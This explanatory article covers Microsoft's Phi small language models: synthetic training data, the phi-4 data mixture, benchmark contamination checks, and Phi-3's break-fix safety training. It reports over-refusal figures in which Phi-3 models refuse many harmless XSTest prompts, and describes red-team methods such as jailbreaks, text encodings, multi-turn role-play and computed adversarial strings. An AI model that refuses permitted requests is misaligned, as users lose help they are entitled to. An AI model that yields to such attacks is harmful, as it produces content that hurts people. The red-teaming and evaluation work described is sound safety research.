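# Microsoft's Phi small language models: synthetic training data, safety training and open release

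## The Phi models and the synthetic data they are trained on

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has published since June 2023. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and a small one can run on a laptop or a phone. Most Phi models have 1 to 15 billion parameters (or weights), the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Phi models have open weights, meaning anyone may download them, but Microsoft keeps most of the training data private.

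The Phi family is best known for learning from large amounts of synthetic data, which is text that a language model, often a larger one, has written or rewritten. Most language models learn mainly from organic data, meaning web pages, books and code that people wrote, and Phi models learn from it too.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, by far the longer one, the model learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Developers measure training data in tokens and call one full pass through a dataset an epoch. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant and shapes what it refuses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

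| Model | Released | Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3B | Python code only; "textbook" data |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3B | Same idea for everyday language and common sense |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7B | Larger model, more filtered web text |
| Phi-3 | April–May 2024 | 3.8B, 7B, 14B | Chat models with extensive safety training |
| Phi-3.5 | August 2024 | 3.8B to 42B | More languages; a 42B version that uses 6.6B parameters per token |
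| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14B | Synthetic data becomes the largest part of pretraining |
| Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-multimodal | February 2025 | 3.8B, 5.6B | Small text model; speech and image input |
| Phi-4-reasoning and variants | April 2025 | 14B, 3.8B | Long written reasoning before the answer |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | July 2025 | 3.8B | Faster architecture for long answers |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 4 March 2026 | 15B | Image input for the reasoning model |

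The vision model appears to be the latest Phi release. Microsoft's newer small model for Windows and the Edge browser is called Aion Instruct, not Phi.

### phi-1 and the textbook idea

Models that write code usually learn from public repositories. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined random samples of this code and found that it was poor teaching material. Many files made no sense without other files. Typical files did little more than define constants or configure buttons, and the algorithms that did appear were often inside complicated, badly documented functions. The team conjectured that a model would learn more from text that was "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced", like a good textbook.

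Microsoft assembled three datasets to train phi-1, a model that writes Python. The first contained about 6 billion tokens of filtered code from the web. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the other two, which contained just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

The filter sorted more than 35 million files and forum posts, about 35 billion tokens in total. GPT-4 rated only about 100,000 of them for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. An existing code model then converted each rated file into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The team trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the ratings from the embeddings. The classifier could then score the whole collection without further calls to GPT-4.

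Filtering alone considerably improved results on HumanEval, a test in which a model must write a short, working Python function from its description. A trial model with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.2% when trained on the unfiltered files, even after about 200 billion tokens. When trained on the filtered files, it reached 17.7% in fewer than half as many training steps, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised the score to 20.1%.

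Variety was hard to achieve in the generated text. A language model tends to produce likely continuations, so a thousand requests for a coding exercise will yield many near-copies of a few exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues borrowed a method from TinyStories, an earlier project in which Eldan and Li put random words into each prompt and required the story to use them. The phi-1 prompts specified a topic and target audience for the textbooks, and mainly constrained the function name for the exercises.

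Pretraining made about eight passes over the web code and textbooks and took less than four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. After pretraining, the model solved 29% of HumanEval problems. Seven more hours of training on the exercises raised that to 50.6%. GPT-3.5, which had generated the textbooks, scored 47%. StarCoder, which has twelve times as many parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 33.6%.

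These scores are from 2023 and don't show what small models can do today. The exercises brought the biggest jump despite making up under 3% of the data, and like the HumanEval tasks, they give the model a function description to complete. Gunasekar and colleagues removed problems similar to the test's before training on the exercises, but concerns that test questions leaked into Phi's training data have persisted. The team also withheld some details of how it generated the text, for proprietary reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild the dataset exactly.

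### How Microsoft made the data for phi-4

Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models in two phases, first mostly on filtered web text and then mostly on synthetic text with a little carefully chosen web material. Phi-4 relied more heavily on synthetic text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, totaling about 400 billion tokens, each with its own source material and sequence of prompts.

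Each of these datasets starts from seeds, many of which are organic. The team selected web pages, books and code with educational potential, split them into passages and scored each passage for its facts and reasoning. They were strict because small errors in a seed could badly damage the documents that a model derived from it.

Questions from forums and other websites went through a different filter. A model answered each question several times, independently. If all the answers agreed, the team dropped the question as too easy. If the answers had nothing in common, they dropped it as too hard or too vague. For the remaining questions, they treated the most common answer as correct. This method avoids the expense of human markers, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake is recorded as the correct answer.

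The team also had a language model search books, scientific papers and code for chains of deduction and turn the key steps into questions and answers. The team says training on these questions and answers can work far better than training on the original text.

Microsoft then used multi-step prompts to rewrite the seed passages as exercises, discussions or structured reasoning tasks. In the next step, called self-revision, a model criticised its own draft against criteria for reasoning and accuracy, and improved it.

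Synthetic code could be checked more strictly than prose. In instruction reversal, a model receives an existing piece of code and writes an instruction that could have led to it. The training example then puts the instruction before the code. The pipeline checks the match by regenerating code from the instruction, and keeps only pairs in which the new code is close to the original. The team also ran synthetic code against tests, a check that doesn't depend on the language model and isn't possible for most prose.

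Human writing remained important throughout. The team collected tens of millions of problems written by people, and its experiments showed that these organic questions were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Many of the collected questions lacked a correct solution, so the team replaced the answers with generated ones and again used a majority vote to improve accuracy.

### Why synthetic text may be easier to learn from

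Abdin and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring generated text where it is available, and neither is that it costs less.

Synthetic text can be easier for a model to follow than human writing because of the order of its words. A person writing up a mathematical solution may put the final answer at the top, having found it last. A model in pretraining must then predict that answer before it has seen any of the work, which is close to impossible. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so its text contains fewer such leaps.

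The other reason for using synthetic data is that it can match the setting in which the model will work. If a fact appears only in a web forum, the pretrained model associates it with forums and is unlikely to produce it in a chat. Restating the fact in the training data in the style of an assistant's answer makes the model more likely to produce it there.

Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments in the report mostly test a looser claim, that synthetic tokens improve a model more than web tokens do. One experiment compared pairs of models trained for the same number of tokens. In each pair, one model was trained on 4 passes through a fixed set of synthetic text, with fresh web text making up the rest, and the other on 12 passes through the same synthetic text and less web text. The second model did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so at least on that test, repeating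 good synthetic text helped more than adding new web text.

### The phi-4 mixture and the loss of knowledge

phi-4 pretrained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, in these proportions:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290B | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic | 40% | 290B | 13.8 |
| Code (organic and synthetic) | 20% | 820B | 2.4 |
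| Academic texts, books and similar | 10% | 580B | 1.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. Synthetic data makes up 40% of about 10 trillion training tokens, or about 4 trillion. Only 290 billion of those are unique, so phi-4 was trained on the synthetic collection about 13.8 times over, compared with little more than once for the web collection.

Given how well repetition works, Abdin and colleagues tested whether web data was still needed. They trained two experimental 13B models, one on synthetic data alone and one on equal shares of synthetic data and web rewrites, and compared them with Phi-3-medium, the previous generation's 14B model. The figures are differences in points.

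| Test | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval (Python) | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP (Python) | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −14.8 | −7.7 |

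The models trained without web data matched or beat their predecessor, Phi-3-medium, on reasoning and coding but fell far behind it on trivia. Some of the gains may come from the new models' newer synthetic sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing web data. Those sources are less likely to explain the drop on TriviaQA, because better synthetic data should have helped there too.

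A likely explanation is that problem-solving methods recur more often than individual facts. The steps for solving an equation are the same in thousands of exercises, so a few hundred billion well-chosen tokens can show them many times. A minor composer's birthplace may appear on only two web pages, and it enters the synthetic collection only if one of those pages serves as a seed or the generating model happens to produce the fact. Rewritten web pages keep some of these facts, which is consistent with their cutting the loss by about half.

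Missing knowledge also affects honesty. The team reports that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, meaning they more often stated false things as fact. A model that has learned what a good answer looks like can produce something similar even when it doesn't know the facts.

The final mixture was a compromise between average test scores and knowledge. In shorter runs with 7B models, the team varied how three quarters of the tokens were split between synthetic data, web text and rewrites. Using only synthetic data for that share scored 0.8 points higher than the final mixture on average across eight tests, but 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA. The team accepted the slightly lower average and observed that post-training closed most of the gap.

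Even so, phi-4 remained weak on facts. It scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 7.6 for Phi-3's 14B model and 39.4 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The drop from 7.6 may overstate the loss of knowledge, because post-training included examples meant to curb hallucination, and a model that declines to guess can lose points on such a test. The gap to GPT-4o is too large to be explained by declining to guess alone.

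### Synthetic data in post-training

Most of phi-4's post-training data was also synthetic. Post-training consisted of one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 8 billion tokens and two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). In the second DPO round, which was fairly conventional, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 answered the same prompts, GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team formed about 850,000 preference pairs. Both DPO rounds included a small amount of safety data. The fuller account of Phi's safety training concerns Phi-3, which went through a "break-fix" cycle of repeated testing and retraining.

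The first round used a new method, pivotal token search. Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so it rewards every token in a correct solution, including any that made success less likely. Abdin and colleagues wanted to reward only the tokens that mattered. They had the model finish a partial answer t₁ … tᵢ many times and used the fraction of correct results to estimate p(success | t₁ … tᵢ), the chance of success from that point. A token is pivotal if adding it changes this chance by more than a set threshold.

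Checking every token this way would take a great deal of computation, so the search splits the answer into segments, discards those over which the chance of success barely changes, and keeps splitting the rest until it reaches single tokens. Each training pair then has the partial answer as its prompt, with an accepted token that raises the chance of success and a rejected token that lowers it. The team used only questions on which the model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard problems. The rejected token often led into a valid method that this particular model tended to carry out incorrectly.

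Abdin and colleagues argue that phi-4's training as a whole goes beyond distillation, the copying of a larger model's abilities into a smaller one. Their main evidence is that phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which they call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6 on GPQA) and competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6 on MATH). Majority votes, code execution and checked answers can explain this, because each filters out some of the teacher's errors.

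### From textbooks to reasoning traces

In 2025 Microsoft shifted its emphasis from textbooks to worked reasoning. For Phi-4-reasoning, it fine-tuned phi-4 on about 1.4 million prompts with solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The team chose prompts near the limit of what phi-4 could do. A variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, added a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries mathematics problems and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. Training directly on a stronger model's solutions is much closer to plain distillation than phi-4's pretraining was. The vision model of March 2026 extended this line of reasoning models to images.

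Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, researchers outside Microsoft, tested the textbook idea in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) by training more than a thousand models on different blends of web and synthetic text. Textbook-style data alone gave notably higher prediction error on many kinds of text, especially when the amount of training data was small. A blend of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text did much better, and with larger data budgets it reached a given error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Prediction error on ordinary text measures something different from exam-style benchmarks, and it probably favours models that have seen ordinary text. Still, both this study and Microsoft's own ablation found that synthetic text works best alongside organic text and poorly as a full replacement.

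### Aion Instruct takes over in Edge and Windows

Phi has been distributed most widely inside Microsoft's own products, where a successor is now replacing it. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) presented a version of Phi for Copilot+ PCs, the company's class of Windows computers for local AI. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) opened a developer preview of Phi-4-mini in Edge so that web pages could use a model on the visitor's own machine. A month later, the company introduced Mu, a model for the Windows settings menu. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent in Windows* (2025), Mu's developers followed the Phi techniques, pretraining it on "educational" tokens and then distilling from Phi models.

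When Microsoft offered developers a preview of the smaller Aion Instruct in June, it explained that Phi-4-mini's hardware requirements had limited the number of devices that could run it (Microsoft, 2026). Aion replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that Phi-4-mini had needed at least 5.5 GB of video memory, whereas Aion also runs on machines without a dedicated graphics card.

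*Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) describes Microsoft's plan to replace Phi Silica in Windows with Aion, a smaller model with 2.3 billion parameters instead of 3.8 billion. Aion accepts up to 32,000 tokens of input, compared with 3,500 for Phi Silica. Al-Joundi gave late November for the first test users and late January 2027 as the target for retail release. Faisal, writing ten days later, put the test rollout in December.

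It is not clear whether Aion continues the Phi recipe. Al-Joundi promised a technical report "soon", but it does not seem to have appeared yet. The model card, summarised in Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), contains a few clues. Multilingual text makes up about 6% of the training data, and Microsoft did not train the model to excel at world knowledge. Aion scores 74.9 on the word problems of GSM8K but 55.2 on MMLU. Phi-4 had a similar imbalance, but a model as small as Aion could show it whatever the training text, because it has little room to store facts.

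The card warns that Aion may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It lists three measures as priorities for improvement, including XPIA, Microsoft's abbreviation for attacks that hide instructions in the text a model processes. Such attacks are a real risk for a model that mainly summarises and rewrites other people's documents. Local Model Watch reports that Microsoft plans to pair the Windows version of Aion with a separate content-moderation model.

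## The break-fix cycle: how Phi-3 was trained for safety

Before post-training, a model may continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Microsoft trained the Phi-3 models to refuse harmful requests through what it calls a break-fix cycle. Testers find failures in the model, developers train it on examples aimed at those failures, and the testers try again. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. The testers came from the Microsoft AI Red Team (AIRT), a group that attacks the company's AI products to find faults before release.

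### The five stages

| Stage | Who did the work | What went to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset curation | Model team | Safety examples for training |
| Safety post-training | Model team | Several candidate models |
| Automated evaluation | Model team | The best candidates |
| Red teaming | AIRT | Reports of harmful behaviour |
| Identifying failures | Not stated | Weaknesses for the next dataset to address |

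The model team started from public safety datasets and improved them, partly by having GPT-4 write new answers. After Microsoft's AI Red Team (AIRT) reported specific risks, the model team built its own datasets to address them. It used each dataset for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO), whichever worked better.

In both SFT and DPO, the team mixed the safety data with the rest of the post-training data. It scored every saved version of the model for both general quality and safety, since a model can become safer by becoming less useful. At this stage, the team compared several candidates trained on different blends of data and passed only the shortlisted ones to AIRT.

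AIRT worked independently of the people who did the safety training. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) explains that AIRT only identifies risks, while product teams develop the fixes.

The cycle centred on the smallest model, Phi-3-mini. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the larger models went through the same red-teaming and trained on the same safety datasets, with slightly more samples.

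### How DPO teaches a refusal

Suppose the prompt x in a DPO example asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour. The preferred answer, y₊, declines and offers to help with a firm complaint instead, and the rejected answer, y₋, writes the threat. Training tries to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋))

r₊ = log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)]

r₋ = log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before DPO gives to it. Each log-ratio r therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can usefully move from the frozen copy.

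At the start, the model and its copy are the same, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then moves r₊ to +2 and r₋ to −3, the refusal becomes about 7.4 times as likely as before and the threat about one twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474. These numbers are illustrative, because Haider and colleagues do not give their settings.

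The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the refusal would then be less likely than it was before DPO. DPO can make a bad answer less likely without making the good one more likely, which is one reason to teach good answers directly through SFT first.

### What the red team tried

AIRT played two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" is an ordinary chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly. The "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the safety training with simple text encodings or publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

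Both kinds of user made single requests and held conversations of five or eight turns. GPT-4 played the low-skilled user in the longer conversations, using AIRT's open-source testing tool, PyRIT. Human testers held the intermediate user's conversations, which built up gradually to the harmful request.

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the operation took six weeks and used over a thousand prompts in 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, phishing, election information and weapons of mass destruction. A language model scored the responses, and testers checked its scores by hand.

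Neither profile represents an expert who computes attacks from the model's weights, though Phi-3's open weights make this possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend the emphasis on simple methods, saying that in their experience these often work as well as computed attacks and real attackers prefer them.

AIRT also ran its tests on three open models, Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and Meta's Llama 3. Haider and colleagues do not report those models' results, so the red-team results cannot show whether Phi-3 was safer than its competitors.

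### The 75% reduction

After several rounds of the cycle, the Phi-3 models gave on average 75% fewer harmful responses. The team measured this on a set of AIRT's own prompts, comparing models with and without safety training. A drop that large is probably real progress, but it is hard to say how much of it would carry over to other prompts.

AIRT's findings had shaped the training data, and Haider and colleagues do not say that they kept the test prompts out of it. If the model trained on close variants of those prompts, the result would mostly show that the team fixed the failures it knew about. Undiscovered failures could still be as common as before.

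The comparison also reveals little about how much repeating the cycle helped. It starts from a model without safety training, so the 75% includes whatever the first, fairly standard round achieved. Haider and colleagues say the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can, but they publish no results after one round to support this. They also don't report the number of rounds or the sizes of the datasets.

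Haider and colleagues do not specify how they calculated the average reduction, and different methods can give different figures. Suppose harmful responses fall from 40% to 20% in one category and from 4% to 0% in another of equal size. The average of the two reductions is 75%, but the overall rate falls from 22% to 10%, a reduction of about 55%. They do warn that the absolute rates in their chart are higher than ordinary users would see, because AIRT wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers.

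Bullwinkel and colleagues make a more modest case for break-fix cycles. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The cycles therefore cannot make a model safe against every attack, but they can make attacks harder. They add that a fix can create new risks, which is a reason to keep testing after each one.

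### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a public test, measures this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A model should explain how to "kill a Python process", for example, but not how to kill a neighbour. Haider and colleagues report rates, which correspond to these counts:

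| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 163 | 6 |

Haider and colleagues write that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium. That is fair for the unsafe prompts, where a gap of 5 in 200 could easily be chance. But Phi-3-medium refused 31 of the safe prompts and Llama 3 refused 6, which is a substantial difference for someone using the model as an assistant.

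Phi-3-small refused 35 more unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium, but also 35 more safe ones. The two models were trained on the same safety datasets, so the safety data alone did not determine how cautious each model became.

Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. The table shows this tendency, but the size of the trade-off varies by model. Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini but refused only about a tenth as many harmless ones, so much of Phi-3-mini's over-refusal was avoidable.

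### Longer conversations

XSTest uses single prompts. To test longer conversations, Microsoft had GPT-4 play an adversarial user and then grade how harmful the model's responses were. The figures below are the percentages of responses at or above a set level of harm, so lower is better.

| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
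| Reproducing protected text | 24.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Continuing harmful content | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarising harmful content | 14.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 15.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 13.0 |

All three Phi-3 models did better than Gemma and Llama 3 on protected text and on continuing harmful content. Llama 3 did best on summarising harmful content. On jailbreaks, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium did slightly better than Gemma, and Phi-3-mini did slightly worse. A fifth test measured how far answers strayed from information in the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 4. Phi-3-medium scored best at 0.21, but Phi-3-mini, at 0.60, did worse than Llama 3, at 0.33.

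Phi-2 can serve as a rough check on the 75% figure because it refused almost nothing on XSTest. Phi-3-mini's rate of continuing harmful content was 76% lower than Phi-2's, but its jailbreak rate was only 18% lower and its rate for protected text was the same. Phi-2 is a smaller, older model, not Phi-3-mini before safety training, but the comparison suggests that the gains varied widely by type of harm.

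AIRT noticed that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may make them easier to jailbreak. In the table, however, Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three, had the highest jailbreak rate.

Microsoft also tested whether models can recognise harm in a prompt. On the ToxiGen test, for example, all three Phi-3 models detected hate speech better than Gemma and Mistral. A model that recognises hate speech may still write it, so these scores are weaker evidence of safe behaviour.

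### Safety in other languages

The Phi-3 red teaming was in English. Phi-3.5 handled more languages, so AIRT asked fluent speakers to test its largest version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages, though its refusals were often in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues were surprised that this behavior extended to the other languages, because the post-training had been only in English.

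Automated tests gave less even results. Microsoft used XSafety, a translated set of prompts, to measure how often the models refused in five languages. Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of the prompts in German, 87% in French and 86% in Spanish, but 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Phi-3.5-MoE did better in Japanese, at 71%, and worse in Chinese, at 66%.

XSafety contains about 2,800 prompts in each language, so Phi-3.5-mini failed to refuse roughly 1,120 in Japanese and 330 in German. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that professional proofreaders checked the translations, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the gap.

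Phi-3.5-mini's low refusal rate in Japanese is a reason for closer testing, but it doesn't measure harm, because a response that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. One of XSafety's 14 sets covers commonsense safety, where helpful advice may be the right answer. In the separate test of continuing harmful content, the model failed 1.0% of the time in Japanese and 1.6% in Spanish, although it refused far more XSafety prompts in Spanish.

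AIRT found a clearer weakness in long conversations. Testers who had Phi-3.5-MoE play a role over several turns obtained sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language they tested, including English. AIRT did little testing in less widely used languages, so the model's safety there remained largely unknown.

MLCommons, an outside body, has also graded Phi-3.5. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an English-language safety test called AILuminate, Phi-3.5-MoE received "Very Good", the same grade as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one step above OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-3.5-mini received "Good" on the French version.

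These grades are useful because Microsoft didn't award them, but they are relative. MLCommons generally compares each system with the two safest open-weight models under 15 billion parameters, and "Good" means competitive with the current state of the art. The English test is also designed around naive or moderately knowledgeable users, much like AIRT's two profiles, so it is weak evidence of how a system would handle expert attackers.

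### From phi-4 to the 2026 vision model

AIRT tested phi-4 for two weeks. Abdin and colleagues report that the model behaved much like Phi-3 and had strong defences against jailbreaks, encodings and multi-turn attacks. But AIRT found several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training.

AIRT also used an algorithm to find strings of text that defeated Phi-3-medium's safeguards, and these strings did not work on phi-4. This was a fairly easy test because the strings were found using a different model. An attacker with phi-4's weights can run the algorithm on phi-4 itself.

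Abdin and colleagues count phi-4's safety examples together with "unknown" examples, which teach the model to admit when it does not know something. The combined group made up 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first round of DPO (1.2%) and about 44,000 of 842,000 in the second (5.2%).

In Microsoft's simulated conversations, phi-4 reproduced protected text in 12.1% of cases, about half Phi-3-medium's rate. Its jailbreak rate was also lower, at 7.3% compared with 11.1%, but it continued harmful content more often, in 3.6% of cases compared with 1.0%. GPT-4o graded phi-4, whereas the Phi-3 figures match earlier results graded by GPT-4, so the change of grader may explain part of these differences.

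In early 2025, Microsoft used almost the same method for Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal as it had for Phi-3. The main change, according to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), was to translate the safety data into other languages with GPT-4o-mini. Phi-4-mini produced harmful content in 3.9% of test responses on average across eight languages, compared with 6.3% for Phi-3.5-mini. Chinese remained the weakest language, at 6.25%.

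Phi-4-mini gave harmful responses less often when English prompts included known jailbreaks. Its rate fell from 3.75% to 1.25%, while Phi-3.5-mini's rose from 4% to 7.5%. Microsoft attributes the drop to the new model's apparent ability to detect jailbreaks. That ability would help less against unfamiliar ones, and AIRT-style testing by an independent Microsoft group found that Phi-4-multimodal was more susceptible to persuasion and manipulated context.

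Phi-4-mini refused safe prompts about as often as Phi-3.5-mini. It refused 52 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 53 for Phi-3.5-mini and 39 for Llama 3.2 3B. But it refused more of the 200 unsafe prompts than Phi-3.5-mini, 187 compared with 174.

Speech brought a new kind of risk, because a voice can seem to reveal personal traits. When testers asked Phi-4-multimodal to infer attributes such as a speaker's religion or medical conditions, it did so on 27% of prompts. A system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) cut this to 0.4%, but each developer has to include one. The model's safety training used synthetic speech made from the text datasets and did not cover audio-specific attacks.

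Phi-4-reasoning learned its safety behaviour, like its mathematics, from o3-mini. Microsoft gave o3-mini safety prompts with detailed guidelines, then removed the guidelines before training Phi-4-reasoning on the answers. The aim was for Phi-4-reasoning to follow the guidelines without seeing them, but it often repeats versions of them in the reasoning it writes before an answer.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) says that Phi-4-reasoning did slightly worse than phi-4 on automated tests of jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of intellectual property, but gives no figures for the decline. It also cautions that automated judges struggle with long reasoning. A judge may flag a model for restating a harmful question or considering a hypothetical, and may miss a real problem elsewhere in the text.

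For the vision model of March 2026, the developers combined public safety datasets with their own examples of requests to refuse. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes automated red teaming but no AIRT exercise and no repeated break-fix rounds. The model failed 1.4% of the text safety tests and 4.5% of those with images. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already found that another vision model usually refused harmful instructions in text but often obeyed them in images. The Phi report gives neither the number of test prompts nor results for other models, so the failure rates are hard to compare with those of earlier Phi releases.

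## Whether leaked test questions inflate Phi's benchmark scores

Phi models have often matched much larger models on public tests. Since 2023, critics have suspected that some of this success comes from benchmark contamination, meaning that the training data contained test questions or close variants of them.

### Four reasons for a high score

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or reworded versions of them, which is contamination. It can also do well because it was trained on thousands of exercises in the same format, or because it has the skill the test is meant to measure. Training on similar exercises is harder to judge than contamination. A student who works through old exam papers learns something, but the exam mark may overstate how well that student would do on a different kind of paper.

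New questions can help to separate these explanations:

| Reason for the high score | New questions in the same style | The same skill in another form |
|---|---|---|
| Copied questions | Score falls | Score falls |
| Reworded questions | Score falls | Score falls |
| Practice on the format | Score holds up | Score falls |
| Real skill | Score holds up | Score holds up |

Real models usually combine several of these, and synthetic data makes them harder to tell apart. The teacher model that writes the data was trained on a large part of the web, which may include published tests and their solutions. When a developer prompts it for a school word problem, it may produce a close variant of a test question, with nothing to identify it as one.

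Synthetic data also makes it easy to train a model for a particular test. For *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), a team that included several Phi authors, created 12.3 million school arithmetic problems with Python solutions. They wanted to get small models above 80% on GSM8K, a public test of such problems. Even if none of the problems copied a test question, a model trained on them would have been trained on far more questions of this kind than most competing models.

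### How a reworded question passes a filter

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for runs of words that a training text shares with a test. For phi-4, Microsoft strengthened its filter and used it to check training data against 20 benchmarks. As Abdin and colleagues describe it, the filter removes a text that shares any run of 13 words with a test question, unless the run is a common phrase. It then counts shared runs of seven words and removes the text if they make up too large a fraction of the text or the question, whichever is shorter.

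The team gives the example of a test question about a boat with ten oarsmen. Their average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg, and the model must find the new man's weight. A problem in a public training set told the same story but gave the new man's weight, 71 kg, and asked for the number of oarsmen. A model trained on it would have seen the answer to the test question. The filter caught the problem because both texts contained the same 13 words in a row, "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new".

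Suppose a teacher model had written this instead: "A rowing club swaps its 53 kg member for someone heavier, which lifts the mean for all ten rowers by 1.8 kg. How heavy is the newcomer?" The calculation is still 53 + 10 × 1.8 = 71, but the two texts share no run of seven words, so the filter would let the new version through. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can miss rephrased questions, so it is somewhat uncertain how well phi-4 handles new questions.

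### What Microsoft found when it checked phi-1

In 2023, phi-1's developers, Gunasekar and colleagues, searched for leaked HumanEval problems in the roughly 880,000 synthetic exercises that had given the model its biggest gain on that Python test. Only four of the test's 164 problems shared a run of 13 words with an exercise, and all four matches were false positives.

The team then compared the code itself. It used embeddings to find programs with similar meaning, and it found programs with similar structure by comparing their syntax trees, which leave out names and comments. Under a strict definition of similarity, 71 of the 164 problems had at least one close match among the exercises.

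phi-1 had solved 58 of those 71 problems, but only 25 of the other 93. The team removed about 42,500 exercises that resembled HumanEval problems and retrained the model. The new version solved 53 of the 71 and 30 of the 93, so its total stayed at 83, or 50.6%.

With a looser definition of similarity, the team removed 354,000 exercises, about 40% of the dataset. The model retrained on the rest solved 74 problems (45.1%), while StarCoder, a much larger model, solved 68 with a helpful prompt. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance.

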